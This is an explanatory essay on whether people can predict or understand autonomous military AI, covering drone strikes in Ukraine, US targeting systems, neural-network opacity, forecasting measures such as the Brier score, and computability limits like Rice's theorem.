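# Can humans predict or understand the decisions of advanced autonomous military AI?

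## The systems in question and the argument about them

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work in war that used to need a person's eyes or judgement, such as recognising a tank in a camera image, sifting intelligence or proposing the next target. Some of it controls weapons, and much of it advises the people who do. Governments have debated AI-controlled weapons for more than a decade. According to Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), that debate centres on the wish that AI should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand.

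Whether people can predict a military system's decisions is a separate question from whether they can understand them, because either is possible without the other. A sailor can predict the tide from a printed table without knowing about the moon's pull, and a crash investigator can explain an accident that nobody foresaw. Some philosophers object to the word "decision" here. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes and cannot literally decide anything. This objection makes little difference to prediction, and "decision" can mean whatever the system selects, recommends or does.

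Armed forces are pursuing autonomous weapons before this question is settled. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed such a command, and an internal memo issued two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan. The weapons are not yet in mass use, but analysts have recorded them in Russia's war on Ukraine and in American strikes on Iran, according to AFP, as relayed in LB.ua's *В ООН обговорить заборону автономної зброї зі штучним інтелектом* (2026).

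### Weapons, advisers and agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US military's Directive 3000.09 both define it in nearly these words. The ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, which matters a good deal for prediction. The definition concerns what the weapon does, and as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, not every autonomous weapon relies on AI. For example, a device that fires at any heat source above a certain size would qualify without using AI.

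The best-documented case of 2026 took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station on 6 July. Operators had picked the station as the destination but had not designated a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Software on one drone then selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. This differs from what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, now routine on both sides, in which a person designates the target and software only steers the drone in the final seconds.

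The drone's hardware is not in much doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reported that Nvidia recognised its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells from $249, in photographs of the recovered modules. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators inferred the drone's autonomy from wreckage that held cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator, and from unencrypted code that listed the classes of object the drone was to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* treats the missing antennas and the computing modules as one indication among others. The inference is a good one, but these accounts all go back to a single newspaper investigation, which relied heavily on officials of one side in the war.

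Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who makes the decision. The largest known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Both men were promoting the programme, so the claim that it helped with the strikes deserves more caution than the fact that the military uses it.

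Maven's recommendations are harder to establish. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said that Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond, and both companies declined to comment.

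A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent uses such a model to carry out a task. The model writes out a step, such as a database search. Other software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

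That release is first-hand evidence of little beyond the launch and the stated purpose. It names no model, gives no results, and describes testing as still to come. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence official outside the programme said many defence offices were starting to deploy agents, and that keeping track of how every agent performs was a major challenge.

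The categories overlap, because "agent" describes how a system works, while "decision-support system" and "autonomous weapon system" describe what it is for. Agent Network is decision-support software made of agents. If the same agents were given authority to select a target and launch a missile at it, they would become part of an autonomous weapon system.

### Written rules and trained networks

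In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials as saying that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed their tasks as programmed. "As programmed" is a loose description of much of modern AI, because nobody programmed the part that does the recognising.

In older, rule-based software, an engineer writes out the conditions for an action. For example, a ship's defence system might be programmed to fire if an incoming object flies faster than 300 metres a second and its course will pass within 500 metres of the ship. Anyone who can read the rule can predict what it will do with given sensor readings and can tell afterwards which condition triggered the shot, even if the rule is a bad one. Wood and Rebera therefore count rule-based AI as generally transparent, along with some small trained models.

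A neural network works by arithmetic that no engineer wrote down. An image enters as a long list of numbers, one or more for each dot in the picture. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs *x* by stored numbers called weights, *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes on the result if it is positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. After many layers, the network produces a final number, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "military vehicle".

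The weights start out random, and training sets them. A program feeds the network a labelled picture, measures the error *L* between the score and the right answer, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then shifts every weight a little in the helpful direction:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After many repetitions the scores are mostly right. People chose the pictures, the labels and the layout of the network, but the weights came from these repeated adjustments.

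An engineer can print every weight in the resulting network and redo the whole calculation by hand, though this would take a few lifetimes. But a weight of 0.37 between two units means nothing alone, because the same weight helps score tanks, tractors and school buses, and its effect depends on thousands of others. The full list of weights is enough to compute the score, but it doesn't show which features of the picture the score depends on. These might be a gun barrel, churned mud, or lighting like that in the training photographs. Someone who asks why the system called an object a tank wants to know those features, and can't read them off the list.

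Investigators who examined the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia could read which classes of object its developers wanted it to attack. They could not tell from that list which shapes and shadows the network would actually classify as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware reported that the city's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around such tanks to confuse image recognition, but the defenders are guessing at what the network responds to.

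### Systems that stay fixed and systems that go on learning

Most AI systems are static, meaning their weights don't change after training, so the deployed network is the same one that was tested. Continual-learning systems keep updating from new data after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that this troubles the people who certify weapons because a system that learns in the field drifts away from the version they approved, whereas testers can run a static system through known scenarios and record its weaknesses. An enemy can also add to the drift by feeding the system misleading data. The article acknowledges that the reported drone attacks in Ukraine did not involve continual learning.

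Writers often blur the line between systems that learn during use and systems with frozen weights. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, refers to the ability of machine-learning systems to adapt in real time. If that means responding differently to different scenes, a frozen network does it too, without learning anything. Some systems fall between the two. Developers may retrain a static system every few weeks, and Wood and Rebera note that a new version can then arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. An agent with frozen weights may keep notes on its earlier steps, so that its behaviour changes as the notes accumulate.

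### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify human control by the person's role in the cycle from detection to attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete an attack until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. Officially, Maven keeps a human in the loop. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no human in the loop, since it flew with no link to any operator.

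Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that labels such as "in the loop" are not agreed legal classes. The degree of human control depends on the system's design and on whether an operator has any chance to intervene. A person who approves whatever the system proposes is formally in the loop but has no real control.

Wood and Rebera show how much it can matter whether a person or a machine decides to fire. Suppose an opaque identification system flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a person must make the decision, that person can look at the video, see that the man's hands are empty and let him go. If the same system is part of a weapon with authority to fire, the mistake may kill him, and if the weapon is beyond radio range, no one can call off the attack.

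A hypothetical weapon illustrates these distinctions. A commander launches a patrol drone to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for military vehicles for up to two hours. The drone carries a camera, missiles and a static neural network that gives each object a score, and it may fire at anything that scores above 0.9. In one version, it sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval. In another, it gives the operator twenty seconds to object. In a third, it has no radio link. If a farm lorry loaded with long steel pipes might drive into the area, the commander would want to know before launch whether the drone would fire on it. If the drone did fire, investigators would want to know why.

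The patrol drone is close to drones that already exist. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did this using a map drawn by a person. A closer match is a Ukrainian test from 2024 that became public only in June 2026, through New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten drones searched a stretch of front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they recognised. The evidence is thin. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, it consists of the drone maker's word and an inspection afterwards by piloted drones, with no video of the attack. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the maker said. This is a crude prediction of the overall result, but not of whether the drones would destroy a lorry full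 of pipes.

### The argument in four premises

Many people conclude from facts like these that advanced AI should not hold authority in war. They usually present their argument in pieces, but the full argument has four premises.

1. Advanced AI is opaque: people cannot follow the route from what goes into the system to what comes out. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, reply that they can already read parts of that route, so that opacity comes in degrees and may shrink.
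2. What is opaque, or more capable than we are, cannot be foreseen. The usual answer is that people forecast plenty of things they cannot explain, given a long enough record of how those things behave.
3. War makes foresight harder, because conditions change quickly and an enemy works to deceive. Defenders of the systems answer that a commander can restrict the place, the time and the permitted targets until the conditions of use resemble those of the tests.
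4. Without foresight or understanding, humans cannot direct such systems safely or lawfully, and the errors could be catastrophic. Against this stands the comparison with soldiers, whose minds no commander can read and whom armies direct all the same.

Few advocates give all four equal weight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz starts from the claim that many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes, and wants a treaty. The ICRC stresses the law, arguing that users who cannot predict and limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. Campaigners emphasize catastrophe. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, imagines a partly false intelligence assessment that leads to a targeting recommendation, which is approved in seconds and sends out a swarm of drones, possibly in a region where nuclear powers face each other. Much of the danger in that scenario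 comes from speed, because an officer with five seconds could not check even a perfectly transparent system.

Some versions of the argument could stop applying as the technology improves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that today's leading AI systems are not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, LB.ua reported. Better engineering could resolve that objection, but not the claim that a more capable system is unforeseeable in principle. That claim does not depend on opacity, because a planner might find a move its users had not thought of even if they could see every step it took.

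The premises also have different consequences for each system. If the patrol drone's network misjudges the lorry and the drone has no radio link, the error leads to a strike. If Maven misjudges it, the error goes onto a list, where an analyst may catch it. In a chain of agents, the mistake may be several steps back, in a summary of a summary, while the commander sees only a clearly presented option.

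## What it means to predict a decision, and to understand one

Before launching the patrol drone, a commander might want to know how often its network will label objects correctly, whether it will fire on the lorry full of pipes, and who will have been killed by the end of the two-hour patrol. Someone may be able to answer one of these questions well but not another. What counts as understanding also varies, because an engineer and an operator want different things explained.

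### Three kinds of predictability

Holland Michel distinguishes a kind of predictability for each of the commander's questions. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, training or earlier use. If the drone's network labels 97% of objects correctly both in trials and over the front line, its technical predictability is high. It would be just as high if both figures were 60%, even though the drone would be too inaccurate to be useful.

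Operational predictability is how well someone can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission, such as firing on the lorry. It depends a good deal on the setting. The same drone, with the same error rate, is harder to anticipate over a market town than over an empty plain, because the network has hundreds of objects to judge instead of a few.

Outcome predictability is how well someone can anticipate the effects of using the system, given both the system and the setting. The drone may find and hit a tank, exactly as the commander expected, but also set fire to a fuel store that was on no map. The outcome can also be fairly predictable when the individual actions are not. A commander who can't say which of forty vehicles the drone will attack may still know that all forty are enemy armour with no civilians for miles.

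Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability more simply, as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. They apply this definition to correct results as well as errors. Even a system with no design fault, they argue, may produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. For example, if the drone's network labels a military ambulance as a military vehicle with a score of 0.95, the label is correct, and an engineer who counts mislabelled pictures would record a success. The shot would also follow the rule, but the laws of war protect the ambulance.

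Predictability also comes in degrees. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues place weapons on a spectrum and doubt that either end occurs in practice. Mechanical devices that hardly adapt lie near one end, and weapons too erratic for any military to deploy lie at the other. Hardware and software also limit what a machine can do, so a drone with two missiles cannot fire a third, however its network classifies the lorry. Blanchard and colleagues allow that a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* links risk to the power of the munitions, which suggests that the same unpredictability matters more in a missile than in a camera.

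### Systems that seldom fail and failures that surprise

Reliability is the extent to which a system avoids failure. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes it from predictability because a system can fail predictably. Suppose the drone never recognises a vehicle under a camouflage net. It is unreliable against such vehicles but perfectly predictable, so a commander who knows about the nets can send a foot patrol instead. Another network might mislabel one object in ten thousand, with no pattern that anyone has found. It would be far more reliable, but nobody could predict which objects it would mislabel.

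Predictability is of little use without reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, points out that a model that always fails is fully predictable. The paper argues that developers and buyers should weigh the two qualities together, and gives an example where this could change their choice. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents tackle navigation tasks, an entrant named Sparklemotion was more accurate than one named Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. Someone who needed to know in advance when to rely on an agent might sensibly choose Juohmaru.

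A common complaint about military AI is that it fails in surprising ways. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate. This contrast is fair for a newly developed system, but a context-dependent failure is no longer surprising once someone has found the context that causes it, which is the job of testers.

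The harder cases are contexts that nobody thought to try. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because they are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. We can know that a system will fail without knowing how, just as an insurer can be sure that some houses in a city will burn down this year without being able to name one. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, see a problem for assigning blame. If all autonomous systems fail sooner or later, a commander could foresee some harm, even where no one could have foreseen the particular harm that occurred.

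### Two forecasters and one drone

Suppose the drone's network has labelled objects correctly in 97% of a long series of trials. A staff officer who knows only this figure gives every label a 97% chance of being correct. A test engineer has gone through the mistakes and noticed that most happened when low sun threw glare into the camera. The network is right 75% of the time in the 10% of cases with glare, and 99.4% of the time in the rest. The engineer therefore puts the chance of a correct label at 75% when there is glare and 99.4% when there isn't.

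Both forecasters are calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The network is right in 97% of the cases where the officer says 97%, and in 75% of the cases where the engineer says 75%. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, also rewards knowing one case from another. It counts each outcome as 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong, subtracts the forecast, squares the difference and averages the squares over all cases. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The officer's score is:

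0.97 × (1 − 0.97)² + 0.03 × (0 − 0.97)² = 0.0291

The engineer's score has a part for each condition:

glare: 0.75 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75)² = 0.1875

no glare: 0.9944 × (1 − 0.9944)² + 0.0056 × (0 − 0.9944)² ≈ 0.0055

overall: 0.10 × 0.1875 + 0.90 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.0237

The small difference between 0.0291 and 0.0237 matters in practice. In a thousand decisions the network makes about thirty mistakes, and twenty-five of them fall among the hundred decisions with glare. If the commander grounds the drone while the sun is low, it makes a tenth fewer decisions and five-sixths fewer mistakes. Only the engineer can recommend this, because every decision looks equally risky to the officer.

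The officer's predictions are even worse for whole missions. If the drone must judge twenty objects and the officer treats the mistakes as independent, the predicted chance of a mission without error is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. But glare may well last for a whole flight. In that case, the chance of a faultless mission is 0.9944²⁰, or about 89%, without glare and 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, with it. Although the officer's 97% is correct, the 54% calculated from it is far too low for flights without glare and far too high for flights with it.

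Researchers have found the same kind of improvement with real systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports attempts to forecast whether each agent in the Animal-AI competition would succeed at each task, with lower scores indicating better forecasts. Always predicting the more common result scored 0.453, and using the average success rate of all agents scored 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered the score to 0.176. A model that also used three facts about the task, including the reward's size and distance, scored 0.154. In this case, knowing which agent was acting helped more than knowing the details of the task.

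A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger with a map and a weather report can tell which journeys to avoid. Two others fail in no pattern that simple models can detect.

### Who is forecasting, and what they could still learn

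Zhou and colleagues build the forecaster into their definition. They take a class of possible forecasters with a fixed budget of data, time and computing power, and define a system's unpredictability as the best score that any of them could reach:

unpredictability = the minimum, over available forecasters *f*, of the average of S(forecast by *f*, outcome)

S is a scoring rule such as Brier's, so a lower number means that the system is easier to predict. The patrol drone's unpredictability is 0.0291 for forecasters who know only the overall record and 0.0237 for those who can also see the glare. Unpredictability depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the drone, so anyone who calls a weapon unpredictable should specify which forecasters they mean.

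The forecaster may be a person, the system itself or separate software. The patrol drone's network already produces a score, but a score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated. A network whose training data included no glare may still give a score of 0.93 when the sun is shining into the drone's lens. Zhou and colleagues note a similar weakness in language models, whose calibration had been improving until further training on human preferences made it considerably worse.

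Software can learn to predict when another system will fail by training on that system's past successes and failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to predict when four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would fail at reformatting data. They then rejected tasks with less than a 1% estimated chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, but the small model didn't explain why any of the failures happened.

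A decision is easier to predict after seeing the system's output than before the system runs. An operator who receives the picture of the lorry has only one object to judge, but a commander whose drone has no radio link must consider, before launch, everything it might encounter, including vehicles that have not yet driven into the area.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is epistemic, which means that more knowledge would remove it. If most of the mistakes in glare involve wet metal, for example, an engineer who discovered this would score better than 0.0237. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a forecaster who knows everything relevant. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast for every flip is 70%, which scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average.

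A neural network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, in that the same picture gives the same score, although *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts neural networks with deterministic software. The score varies because the picture does. A slightly different angle or a passing cloud changes the input, and according to the framework, a small change in the input can cause a chaotic change in the output. Whether the cloud counts as chance or as the commander's ignorance depends on what the commander could have found out by the time of launch.

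Language models are less simple, because the software around them usually picks each next word partly at random. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models in military decision-making, describes their unpredictability as inherent but also holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both claims can be true if the first is about a model's exact words and the second is about what it recommends. Evaluation can't predict the exact words, though engineers can turn the randomness down. But a hundred differently worded briefings may all recommend the same target, and evaluation can show which target a given kind of situation tends to produce, which is mostly what an officer receiving the briefing cares about.

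Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) measures the feeling, which it divides into epistemic, aleatory and effective parts. An operator may feel certain about what the drone will do and still get a worse Brier score than the officer who always says 97%.

### What opacity is

While developing that measure, the same researchers asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. Most of them brought up prediction unprompted. The sample is small, but the answer matches everyday speech, in which people say they understand a colleague when they mean they know what the colleague will do. For machines, it helps to distinguish understanding from prediction. Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how and why a system acts as it does, and opacity limits it.

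In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the best-known definition of opacity, which makes it relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know every element of it that is relevant to what one should believe about its result. It is essentially opaque to them if the kind of creature they are makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements.

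"All the elements" is a demanding standard, and most large programs don't meet it. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, and weather models are a good example. No meteorologist can follow all the calculations behind tomorrow's forecast, but it is usually good. People rely on some of the most opaque computations in use to make predictions.

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, identifies three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. All three could affect the patrol drone. Its manufacturer may refuse to show anyone the code. Even if the manufacturer shares it, the commander may be unable to read it. And an engineer with full access and long training still can't tell from the weights what the network responds to.

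The causes of opacity need different remedies. A clause in the purchase contract can deal with the manufacturer's secrecy, and a course can teach the commander something about networks. The claim that advanced AI is opaque to everyone rests on scale, because scale prevents even engineers from understanding the system. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) expects this problem to get worse as systems grow more advanced and train on more data, and considers it likely that many existing systems may never be capable of transparency. An explanation method, which produces a human-readable reason for a particular output, doesn't necessarily help, since the system may remain as opaque as before. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, reports that some scholars regard much of what such methods offer as "ersatz understanding".

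In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

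Her distinction applies well to the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. The code, with its list of target classes, gave investigators some structural transparency. A recording of what the camera photographed and how the network scored it would have shown them much of the run, and perhaps whether the propane tanks or something beside them produced the high score. Such a recording helps explain a past strike but is much less useful for predicting what the next drone will do, because that drone will photograph a different street.

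### Secrecy around the machine

Military AI that is opaque because of its scale is usually also opaque because of secrecy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls this the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The algorithm's workings are hard to follow, and the agency that uses it keeps that use classified, so legislators, courts and the public can't easily learn what the system is for, how it performed, or even that it exists.

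Marijan similarly distinguishes between internal transparency, or what a military's own operators can know about a system, and external transparency, which extends to outsiders. Governments are more willing to offer the internal kind. She cites the target-generation and decision-support systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Journalists reported on them and critics asked how they worked, but Israel provided little information and maintained that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement.

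States have a reason for this secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment. Marijan acknowledges that too much openness could show an enemy how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. If Russia published what its drones' networks respond to, the defenders of Zaporizhzhia, who have been trying plastic sheeting, would no longer have to guess what works. Armies use secrecy to try to keep their weapons unpredictable to the enemy while still predictable to their own commanders.

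But secrecy can keep outsiders from predicting a system, which a network's complexity alone does not. Outsiders can forecast how an opaque network will behave if its test record is published. When the record is also classified, a legislator can neither understand the system nor predict it, and has to take the word of the people who bought it. So outsiders sometimes call a weapon unpredictable when its testers can predict it fairly well, and it may indeed be unpredictable to those outsiders.

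### Understanding by someone, on a screen, in twenty seconds

Spazian and colleagues state that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. Both depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the environment, and both get harder to achieve as the system and the environment become more complex. The same summary refers to the "inherently unpredictable and uninterpretable character" of autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with this, because a quality that changes with the user and the environment is not inherent in the weapon.

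How much a person needs to understand depends on the job. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by the disarmament group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that it is crucial for users to understand the system. Marijan asks whether this would require a commander to know how each node of the system is connected. That seems unnecessary for the commander of the patrol drone, who needs to know about the glare, the nets and the pipes, none of which the commander could learn from the network's layout. The engineer who has to repair the network needs to know much more about how it works.

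The interface can make the same network clear or baffling. One screen shows the operator a box around the lorry and the words "military vehicle, 0.93". Another shows the picture at full size, marks the pipes as the part that raised the score most, and warns of glare. The second screen gives the operator something to check, although the marking comes from an explanation method and could be wrong.

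Understanding a decision takes time, which an operator may not have. In the version of the drone that gives the operator twenty seconds to object, even a perfect explanation is useless if it takes a minute to read. Rule-based software can have the same problem. The ship's defence rule about speed and distance is transparent to anyone, but a program could have two thousand such rules, many of them exceptions to others. By Humphreys's definition, that program would be opaque to an officer watching a missile approach but transparent to an engineer who later had a free afternoon to trace the rule that fired.

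### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

A die has six faces and obeys well-understood mechanics, yet nobody can predict the next throw. In 6,000 fair throws, though, the number of sixes will nearly always be within about 60 of 1,000. So even for an object this well understood, predictability depends on whether someone wants to forecast a single throw or the total.

The landmine is the military counterpart of the die. A simple pressure mine contains no software, and a child can understand that it explodes when someone steps on it. But no one can predict who will step on it, or in which year. In Holland Michel's terms, the mine has very poor outcome predictability, for reasons unrelated to opacity.

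Simplicity makes a system's actions easy to predict, but it doesn't make its errors any easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues give another example, a classifier that gives every object the same label. If the patrol drone's network labelled everything "military vehicle", its behaviour would be fully understood and predictable, because it would fire at whatever it met. But predicting which shots would be mistakes requires knowing which objects really are military vehicles, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve.

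People can also predict things they don't understand. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it worked, and scientists still argue about how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Yet an anaesthetist can tell a patient fairly precisely what a dose will do. Similarly, people can predict the behaviour of an opaque network that has a long record of tests in the right conditions. The test engineer could predict the drone's mistakes from the position of the sun without examining the network's weights.

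Wood, a philosopher who has written on explainable AI in the military, generalises from such cases. He argues that soldiers need to predict reliably what a system will do, but can work with it safely without a full explanation of its behaviour. In his view, explanations are mainly for the engineers who design systems or investigate new and unwanted behaviour. This seems right for routine use, but it is less reassuring when new behaviour first appears during an operation and the engineers are not there to investigate it.

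The other two combinations are less surprising. An officer can both understand and predict the ship's two-line rule. The residents of Zaporizhzhia could neither understand nor predict the drones that flew at their petrol station. Since all four combinations exist, proving that a system is opaque does not prove that nobody can predict it, and explaining one strike does not guarantee that anyone will foresee the next.

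### Where opacity does affect prediction

The second premise of the argument against military AI is that nobody can predict the behavior of an opaque system. Writers often infer unpredictability from opacity without defending the inference. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, for example, lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems, but introduces unpredictability by saying that neural networks behave like black boxes. The example of the anaesthetist's patient shows that the inference needs a further premise.

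Anyone who claims that a system's decisions are unpredictable first needs a reason why its past behaviour is no longer a good guide. Conditions may have changed since the tests, or an enemy may be choosing the cases on which the system fails. The system itself may have changed, through retraining or through notes that an agent has accumulated. There could also be a mathematical reason why no forecaster can do better than running the program and observing the result. These problems are distinct from opacity, and most of them can affect a transparent system.

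The premise must also be about the kind of forecast the commander's decision depends on. Over an otherwise empty plain full of tanks, the overall error rate may be all the commander needs, and an opaque system with a good record is then sufficient. But when the decision is about a single lorry, the overall rate is of little use, and the commander needs to know how the network responds to that kind of object.

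Opacity becomes a problem when the record of past behaviour no longer covers the situation. People can use a tide table for an estuary without knowing anything about the moon until someone builds a barrage across the mouth. The table is then wrong, and only a person who knows why the water moves can work out a new one without first collecting years of measurements. Likewise, if nobody has ever tested the drone on steel pipes, its record gives no basis for predicting how it will treat the lorry. An engineer who knew that the network responds to long, straight cylinders could still warn the commander.

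## Mathematical limits on foreseeing what a program will do

Some writers on autonomous weapons cite mathematics as a reason nobody can fully predict such systems. Blanchard and colleagues note that proofs of limits on predicting artificial systems go back to the 1950s, and they cite results by Henry Rice and Cristopher Moore. These results hold even for someone who knows exactly how a system works and what state it starts in.

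### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program may stop with an answer or run forever, for instance by repeating the same loop. Someone who watches it run for a year can't be sure it will run forever, because it might stop the next day. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will stop on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer it correctly for every program and every input.

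Suppose someone had written a checker that could always tell whether a program would eventually stop or run forever on a given input. A programmer could then use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict what that program would do if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

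Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly everything a program might do. It states that any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Behaviour means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not how it is written. *Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) applies the theorem to any non-trivial property of a program, not just to properties of its behaviour. That is too broad, since anyone can check whether a program is under a hundred lines long.

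The proof works by showing that a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem. Take the property "this program will order an attack on a protected site", such as a hospital. Suppose a contractor sells a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it has this property. A customer could use it like this:

1. Choose any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q with two instructions: run P on x, discarding anything P outputs, and then order an attack on the hospital.
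3. Give Q to the checker.

No contractor can build a checker that correctly tells, for every program, whether it will order an attack. If one existed, a customer could write a program Q that simulates a program P on input x and then orders an attack. Q would order the attack exactly when P stops on x, so the checker's answer about Q would also settle whether P stops. The customer could do this for any P and x, which would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that impossible. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) uses the same kind of construction for all non-trivial properties of what programs compute.

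### Systems with no shortcut

A bank can use a single formula to calculate what a savings account will hold in thirty years, without working through every year in between. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argues that many processes have no such shortcut, so the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run them. He calls these processes computationally irreducible.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which governs a row of black and white cells. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour is black, the cell's next colour is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's current colour. Otherwise it is the same as that neighbour's colour. Starting from one black cell, the column of colours below it looks random, and Wolfram knew of no formula that gives the millionth colour without computing the steps before it. He also had no proof that such a shortcut is impossible,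 and in 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove whether one exists.

Moore showed in 1990 that a single moving particle can behave like a computer. The endless decimal digits of the particle's position can store the contents of a computer's memory, and the right forces move the particle so that those digits change as the memory would when a program runs. Determining whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then equivalent to determining whether the program will ever stop. As a result, nearly every question about the distant future of such a system is undecidable, even if its starting position is known perfectly. This differs from ordinary chaos, such as the weather, where forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow, so better measurements help.

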